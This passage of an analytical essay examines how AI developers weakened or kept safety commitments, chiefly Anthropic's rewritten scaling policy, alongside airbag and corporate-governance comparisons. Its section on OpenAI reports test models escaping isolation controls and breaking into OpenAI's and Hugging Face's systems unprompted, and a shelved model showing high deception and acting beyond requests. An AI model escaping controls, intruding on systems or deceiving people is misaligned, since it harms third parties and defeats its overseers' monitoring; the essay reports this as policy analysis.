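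| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop if protections weren't ready, with an escape clause | No general promise, only promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protections against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
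| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at the higher level |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, nonbinding goals |
| Oversight | An officer responsible for the policy and a channel for anonymous complaints | The same, with extra approval for some Risk Reports |

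Anthropic needs extra approval when it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must then approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any better protection that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are as good. If four rivals each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence (an invented figure),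 all four would do so only 41% of the time. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, though it acknowledged in July that this had not yet happened.

The entry-level researcher threshold deserves more attention than it received, because Anthropic was close to it. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. In Anthropic's favour, a report it published on the same day as the announcement, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, covered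 much of what that explanation would have included. But removing the threshold just as it became hard to stay below it still invites suspicion.

Anthropic has since revised version 3.0 four times:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the trust order an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewer.
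- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and adjusted the rules for reports between the regular ones.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the research threshold again. Anthropic must now disclose that it has redacted something, but it no longer has to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees.

Two of these revisions made the research threshold harder to reach, or at least resolved an ambiguity in favor of the stricter reading. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which in version 3.0 could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled that reading out in April. In its example, a field that normally improves ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) to count as moving at double speed. Doubling researchers' productivity may produce much less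 progress than that. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed without AI. It said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had proved difficult to define.

### Did Anthropic dismantle a safeguard?

Anthropic withdrew a promise about protections for models it had not yet built. The filters, access controls and security measures that it used in January 2026 were still in place in March, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any of them.

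Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause still counts as dismantling a safety feature, as Google's deletion of its weapons pledge did. But it was milder than switching off the cooling at Bhopal, because it didn't immediately put anyone in more danger. Any harm would come later, if Anthropic went ahead with a model without the protections it needed.

Anthropic's promise to pause was useful mainly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Anthropic can now say in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, which Williams and Freund expect to draw a much weaker reaction. They worry less about losing the promise than some critics do, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would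 pause.

Anthropic made the decision alone. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same people could restore the promise just as quickly, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it the second time.

### The case for giving up the pause

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a long post, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, defended it at greater length. Their argument has four premises:

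1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one.
2. If a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead.
3. Tests can't show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold, so a pause would not persuade governments or rivals to act.
4. A rule that forces a costly pause puts pressure on a company to judge its models safe.

They concluded that Anthropic should promise only what it could achieve alone and recommend the rest to the whole industry. Some of those recommendations may be impossible for any one company to carry out. Anthropic cited a study by the think tank RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

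Few critics dispute that the danger depends on what every developer does. They object that this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic gave a different impression of its policy. Some recall employees comparing the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others say that people chose careers because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but on this point he is admitting a fault of the company's. However, he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and his own earlier writing had mentioned escape clauses and presented such promises mainly as a step towards regulation. The policy did contain an escape clause, but Anthropic let people overlook it for more than two years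 while it gained goodwill from the promise.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

The claim that a lone pause hands the lead to careless rivals depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 6% if a careless company is in front and 2% if a careful one is, and that a pause would let the careful company cut its own figure to 1% (all these numbers are invented):

| Choice | Chance that the careful company leads | Overall risk |
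|---|---|---|
| No pause | 60% | 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6% |
| Short pause | 55% | 0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 6% = 3.25% |
| Long pause | 10% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5% |

The short pause makes the world safer, but the long one makes it more dangerous. With these numbers, a long pause could still be worthwhile if it had at least a 42% chance of leading to rules that brought every developer down to 1%.

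Anthropic's old promise to pause had no time limit. If the required security was not yet possible, the pause would have lasted until somebody invented it, so the company had good reason to worry. That worry is a much weaker argument against a promise to pause for a few months, which Anthropic did not offer.

Recent events suggest that AI companies can pause briefly without serious harm to their business. OpenAI paused work in August 2026 and remained among the leaders. On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise shows only that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, and it is too early to know whether rivals will gain from the delay.

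It is also unclear how much a careful company loses by falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the company raises standards elsewhere through a "race to the top". For example, it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei (2026) concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that it could draw them into the safety race without being in front.

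But a company can probably fall only so far behind and still have influence. A laboratory whose models were a year out of date would attract fewer of the best researchers, and the safety methods it tested on those models might not work on newer ones. Customers could leave too, as they left Smith & Wesson when it signed its agreement alone.

Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic's decision would then help cause the careless competition that it gave as its reason for the retreat.

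### Unclear tests and hard triggers

Anthropic has good evidence that its tests don't clearly show how risky its models are. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

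The pause was meant both to persuade governments and to stop Anthropic's own models from doing harm. Unclear test results make for weak publicity, as Anthropic says, but that undermines only the first purpose. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it has more reason to hold the model back. Anthropic's 2024 rule followed this reasoning by requiring the company to show that a model was well short of a threshold.

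A pause might have persuaded people even though the tests were unclear, because a company that gives up revenue shows more convincingly that it believes its warnings than one that only publishes them. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have spurred others to act.

The worry is that a company facing an expensive pause will find reasons to score its model just below the threshold for pausing. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar when it changed its assumptions about deposits to get back within its own limit. Critics of Anthropic argue that its policy never guaranteed a pause, and so was not a real commitment, because the leadership could rewrite it at will.

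This objection is partly self-defeating, because a promise with no force could not have put much pressure on anybody, and losing it would matter little. The evidence suggests that the promise had some force. Anthropic developed better filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, and in 2026 it took the trouble to change the text publicly. A revisable promise is weaker than a contract, but it is better than nothing because the company has to explain itself when it backs out.

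Pressure on the people who judge a model is a problem, but Anthropic could have addressed it without dropping its promise to pause, by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic objects that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund answer that promising to use such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

### GovAI's three options

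Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause when its protections weren't ready, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot. The third choice, which they preferred, was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return.

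Their first reaction to version 3.0 had been "rather negative", mainly because of the pause. They became more positive after studying the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which cover models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells. They thought no other leading developer was explaining its decisions to go ahead in as structured a way. They also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow.

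That is a fair case for changing the promise, but the three options leave out intermediate ones. Anthropic could have promised a pause of limited length. It could also have kept the general promise and narrowed the escape clause to apply only if a rival had released a dangerous model, not if one was merely about to build it. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less burdensome additions, such as setting a minimum staffing level for the Roadmap's safety goals or requiring board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability.

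Some evidence since then supports their more positive view. By April, Anthropic had launched the Roadmap's research projects on unusually strong security. In October, it met a goal to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the original target date as January 2027. Anthropic sets and grades these goals itself, so meeting one early could mean that it was too easy, but the company had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

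Critics also argued that if the problem was collective, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone, and the company has moved in that direction. In June 2026, Amodei called for rules that would let governments block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI responded to the same problem by arguing that no single company should decide the pace.

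Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubted Anthropic's sincerity and told Scientific American that Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", and says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A company can sincerely want a law that slows everybody and still refuse to slow down alone. But Anthropic risks little by asking for a law while it is unlikely to pass, so the request alone is weak evidence that Anthropic would welcome one.

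### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI still promised to halt development of a model in its most dangerous category until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

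On paper, OpenAI's clause weakens its commitments less than Anthropic's rewrite does. OpenAI's full requirements apply until a rival has released something, which outsiders can see, and OpenAI must then announce that it is lowering them. Anthropic now starts from its weaker company plans and adopts the stronger standard only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Facebook's election measures showed how much the default can matter. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions for lowering its requirements.

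In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, it would pause further development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing a dangerous threshold unprotected. In February 2025, on the same day that Google deleted its pledge on weapons, DeepMind published a new version that described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. DeepMind added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic made much the same distinction a year later.

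Meta published its first framework that same month. It promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mainly from published policies, research and company disclosures, and from a survey that five companies answered.

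The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have been more lenient. But the texts clearly support the finding for Anthropic, and OpenAI's competitor clause weakens its commitment by any reading. The finding's main fault is that "weakened or eliminated" groups very different changes. OpenAI added a conditional exception, whereas Anthropic removed the general rule. Anthropic still came first in the Index, with a C+, because the pause was only a small part of what the reviewers graded.

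The order of events makes it hard to blame any one company for starting the retreat. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind made some protections depend on what other companies did in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own clause that April. Anthropic dropped its general promise ten months later. The companies may have been copying each other, or all reacting to the same competition and to governments that had lost interest in regulation. Either way, each could cite the others to explain why it would not stop alone.

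### The threshold arrives

In a share prospectus amended on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and contrasts it with the company's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had written one day earlier that it did not think this model met the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company act on expected progress.

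The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, had already reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that AI progress was running at 1.97 times its earlier pace, against a threshold of two. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it.

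The dispute over 1.97 and two supports Anthropic's point that thresholds can be too unclear to settle an argument in public. It also supports Williams and Freund's hopes for the Risk Reports, because an outsider saw the evidence and published a disagreement. But readers could not check all of the evidence. METR said the material it could not share included Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the November decision rests on forecasts.

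The decision is also some evidence for the premise about pressure, because Anthropic admitted to meeting the threshold when the admission no longer forced it to stop. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such a risk, so the lighter consequences may not explain the admission.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have needed security that could stop government-backed thieves. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans, including ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic recommends the stronger security to the whole industry but doesn't promise to have it.

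Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway, which the policy still allowed. Amodei said the delay was to tighten security for the model's weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. Both were among the things the old pause was meant to allow time for. According to Nolan, the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

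Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Companies can keep a promise to pause for a short, fixed time even when they fear losing their lead.

Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait until its protections met a written standard.

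## Safeguards that were kept or restored under pressure

Most of the companies described so far removed or weakened a safeguard. Competition, cost, a new owner and other pressures are possible causes, but removals alone can't show that any of them made the difference, because companies that kept their safeguards may have been under just as much pressure.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 companies face strong competition, and half of those 80 and half of the other 20 drop a safeguard. So 40 of the 50 companies that drop a safeguard face strong competition, as do 40 of the 50 that keep theirs. A researcher who studied only the removals might well blame competition, even though it made no difference.

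In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested how much choosing cases by their outcomes affects findings in her field. She applied the arguments of three well-regarded studies to cases chosen without regard to outcome, and her conclusions differed from the originals every time. The Challenger engineers had also selected their O-ring data by outcome.

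Safeguards that survive are harder to find, because newspapers rarely report a manager's decision to keep paying for an alarm. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, points out that disputes about bias often depend on which comparison is right. The useful comparison here is with surviving safeguards that somebody had a strong reason to remove. Three well-documented examples are General Motors' airbags, OpenAI's restrictions on its own models in 2026, and Anthropic's limits on military use. All three were in the news, so they probably make publicity seem more helpful than it is.

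### General Motors and the airbag

General Motors (GM) first tried airbags in 1,000 fleet cars. Over about a year and 19 million miles, the bags inflated properly in nine crashes and went off by mistake once. GM then sold them as an option on some large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs of the 1974 to 1976 model years. Ernest Starkman, a GM vice-president, told a Senate committee in 1974 that the option would cost around $200 (roughly $1,300 in today's money), according to MotorBiscuit. Some buyers paid more.

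GM had planned to offer airbags on about 50,000 Oldsmobiles and Buicks in 1974 alone. It withdrew the option after the 1976 models, blaming weak demand. By then it had put about 10,000 cars with airbags on the road, fewer than one in every thousand cars it sold in those years.

Critics said that GM had hardly promoted the airbag. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, a study based on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, found that buyers' fears and doubts made it easy to dismiss the device as poor value. The study was meant to support the US road-safety regulator's campaign for airbags, which could have biased it toward blaming the selling rather than the product. But GM also had less reason to sell airbags hard as the government kept postponing a rule that would have required them or an equivalent.

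The rules then changed several times, which makes it possible to compare what the same company did with much the same device under different obligations:

| Model years | What the law required | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | Nothing beyond seat belts, though a stricter rule was pending | Sold airbags as an option, then withdrew them |
| 1982 | Airbags or automatic belts in large cars, until the government cancelled the rule in 1981 | Promised airbags in its large cars, then dropped the plan |
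| 1987–97 | Airbags or automatic belts, phased in by 1990 | Fitted automatic belts in many models and gradually moved to airbags |
| 1998 onwards | Airbags in the front seats of every new car | Fitted airbags |

In *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader describes how GM broke its promise to put airbags in its large 1982 cars. GM's president, Pete Estes, made the promise to the transportation secretary in November 1979, then telephoned the department the next year to withdraw it. Nader was a fierce critic of GM, but the reversal is not in doubt. GM could drop the airbags because the rule also accepted automatic belts, which were cheaper.

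In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation of the federal rule on automatic crash protection, and a new rule followed in 1984. It again let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and GM mostly chose belts. Congress did not specifically require airbags until 1991, in a law that took effect with 1998 model-year cars. GM could then no longer withdraw airbags as it had before.

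This is close to a controlled comparison, but other things besides the law had changed by 1991. Chrysler had made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars, GM had brought back the option on an Oldsmobile in 1988, and most states required seat belt use, which made safety equipment seem less of an imposition. Airbags would probably have spread without the 1991 law, as side airbags later did before any rule effectively required them. The law's clearest effect was to extend airbags to the last and cheapest models and prevent companies from dropping them in a bad year.

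Making the airbag compulsory also carried a risk. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed serious injuries in GM's original airbag cars. Many happened in minor or moderate frontal crashes that left the passenger compartment intact, and tests with dummies and animals indicated that an inflating bag could cause such injuries in anyone sitting too close. The regulator later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, and many of the dead were children or short drivers. It allowed weaker bags from 1997, and most of the deaths were in older cars. The regulator estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, so the mandate was justified, but it worked as well as it did partly because the regulator could still change the specification.

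### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

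Over the next four months OpenAI made a series of costly decisions:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July | Stops its most capable models from running code or reaching the internet in its research systems, then restores these uses one at a time |
| July–August | Pauses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards, for two weeks on the models it plans to release |
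| 7 August | Slows work on Astra, a coming model, because it may reach the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | Announces that its largest planned training run is on hold and that it will revise its Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 28 September | Confirms that it will not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
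| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join it in taking these steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and noted that neither company was stopping.

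Astra was the first model to receive Critical, the top rating in OpenAI's framework. For cybersecurity, the rating means that a model can find unknown flaws and break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development at that level. Three weeks before it announced the rating, it suspected that Astra might be Critical, so it paused some of the model's training and continued smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both the rating and the decision that Astra was safe to release, so the formal rating never stopped any work. Acting on suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof, but it also meant that OpenAI decided for itself how much of a halt the promise required.

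OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because no accident involving that model forced it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

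Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Evidently, a good result for one version did not guarantee a good result for the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, so the decision probably delayed its next major release by less than two months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the new model is also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

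In February, California's SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, but when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, it read an unclear passage in the way that required fewer safeguards. In August, under the same law and the same chief executive, it did more than the framework's text clearly demanded. The accident is the obvious difference, but Astra was also far better at hacking than the February model, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI also made its disputed change to the Preparedness team that summer, so not everything moved towards caution.

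OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could strengthen or weaken its safeguards. The company said in August that it wanted the rules to cover training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would be stricter than the old text. But the company was still working on the framework, and a general rewrite also makes it easy to drop an inconvenient promise.

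### A cost that later managers will notice

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The estimate applies only to those models, though some coverage implied that it meant a fifth of all the company's computing. If running them cost $5 billion a year (an invented figure), monitoring would add $1 billion. OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the company will have to absorb it, at least at first. The company also warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

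In November OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models, inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This monitoring will be harder to sustain once the managers who remember the July incident have moved on, because their successors will know exactly what it costs but will have to guess at its benefit, as Facebook's analysts did with the limit on group invitations.

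OpenAI's own goal could make it easier to justify cutting the monitoring. It wants future models to be so well aligned that the monitors never need to step in. If it succeeds, a manager will have a long record without interventions to show the finance department. That record might mean that the models are safe, or only that they haven't yet encountered a situation that would lead them to misbehave. Replacing monitoring with better-aligned models would be risky, because the monitoring exists for the cases where alignment fails.

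### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was running on the American military's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers allow every lawful use, which would have meant removing those limits.

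The Pentagon said it had no intention of doing either. It objected that a private company should not decide what the armed forces of an elected government may do within the law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, it could lose the contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage.

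Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected more narrowly on weapons, saying that current AI was not reliable enough to operate without human control, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make it more reliable.

President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth applied the label. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said the deal contained similar limits, but it had accepted the "lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected. After complaints, OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance.

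Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, under 1% of its sales at the time. The label put much more revenue at risk, because companies that worked for the military began to wonder whether they could use Claude at all. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though Anthropic was seeking an injunction and so had strong reason to emphasise the damage.

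Consumers reacted the other way, making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, while many people deleted ChatGPT. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Many of Anthropic's customers apparently saw its limits as protecting them, unlike Smith & Wesson's buyers, who had punished that company for accepting limits.

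Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably be harmed, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether a supplier may set conditions of this kind.

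Opponents of military AI were less impressed than the new customers. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that American forces used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Later reports described its use in the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. Critics object that neither use necessarily crossed Anthropic's lines, since the limits allow Claude to help people choose targets and spy on anyone outside the United States. This is a fair criticism of how little the limits cover, but Anthropic still kept them when dropping them would have cost it much less.

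### What kept these safeguards in place

Four possible causes stand out: a recent accident, a legal duty, a public and specific line, and a leader with a personal stake. Setting the survivors beside similar safeguards that companies dropped or narrowed gives a rough test of each:

| Case | Recent accident | Legal duty | Public, specific line | Leader's own stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
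| GM airbags, 1976 | No | No | No | No longer | Withdrawn |
| GM airbags, 1998 onwards | No | Yes | Yes, in the law | No | Kept |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | No | To follow its own framework | Wording disputed | Unclear | Read narrowly |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Yes | To follow its own framework | Partly | Unclear | Strengthened |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Kept |
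| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | No | No, since it could rewrite the policy | Partly | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Deleted |

Seven cases can't settle much, especially since several of these judgements are debatable. They do rule out some simple answers.

A legal duty has the best record of making a safeguard last. GM has had several chief executives and a bankruptcy since the airbag law took effect, and its cars still have airbags. But the law has to name the safeguard, or a company can choose a cheaper one, and the public has to tolerate the safeguard. The seat-belt interlock also had the force of law, but it lasted little more than a year because the public would not tolerate it.

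Accidents push companies to add or restore safeguards faster than laws do. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and Uber put a second person back in its test cars after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Boeing restored some inspections when its union pressed for them, though two of its 737 MAX airliners had also crashed by then. The effect can also fade quickly. Facebook restarted emergency measures during the Capitol riot but ended most of them within six weeks.

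The evidence that public, specific commitments protect safeguards is mixed. Google's weapons pledge was as clear as Anthropic's limits, and Google deleted it anyway. One difference is that nobody had publicly given Google an ultimatum. After Hegseth gave Anthropic one, customers, employees and rivals were watching to see whether it would give in, so a retreat would have been humiliating. Google could change its principles when it chose and describe the change as an update. Specific commitments may therefore hold up better against an open demand than against a quiet review.

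An even closer comparison is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company withdrew on 24 February, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon. The same leaders gave up one commitment and defended another in a single week. The military limits were already in force and could be stated in a sentence, whereas the promise to pause concerned future models and depended on unclear tests. What Anthropic stood to lose probably mattered too. It could survive without the Pentagon, but it believed it might lose its place among the leading developers if it paused for long.

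A leader's personal stake is difficult to separate from the public line, because Amodei had put his own name to both. A personal stake clearly isn't enough by itself to protect a safeguard. Demis Hassabis had one in keeping DeepMind out of military work, but he still helped announce the end of Google's pledge. GM's president, Ed Cole, supported the airbag, but he retired in 1974, the year GM put it on sale to the public.

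## How a safety commitment can be made hard to undo

A safety commitment that has to outlast the people who made it, or their enthusiasm for it, must be hard to weaken no matter who runs the company. Weakening it must take money or time, require other people's consent, or hurt the company's reputation.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how giving up some freedom in advance can make a promise believable. He was writing about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, where nobody believes a promise if the person making it will be better off breaking it when the time comes. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. Schelling also observed that companies benefit when they can be sued, because few people would lend to a firm that no court could force to repay.

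In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a company keeps a promise while

K > G

where G is what the company would gain by breaking the promise and K is what breaking it would cost. In the keep-or-drop calculation, K is an extra cost of removing the safeguard.

In a race, the gain from breaking a safety promise (G) grows. A month's lead is worth more as the market gets bigger, and a company loses more by waiting when a rival doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a promise would cost a company $1 billion (K) and gain it $200 million today, and that the gain doubles every year. The gain would exceed the cost after about two years and four months. Doubling K to $2 billion would make the promise last only one year longer. It is more useful to make K grow with the company, for example by setting a fine as a percentage of revenue, or to hold G down by binding rivals too.

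According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept the lost returns. Anthropic's share prospectus suggests how large G has become. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself, and that it won't slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic did delay its next model alone, but only by about six weeks.

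K also depends on how likely outsiders are to notice. If a company would lose $1 billion if caught undoing a safety commitment, but puts the chance of being caught at only one in ten, its expected cost is $100 million.

### Public pledges

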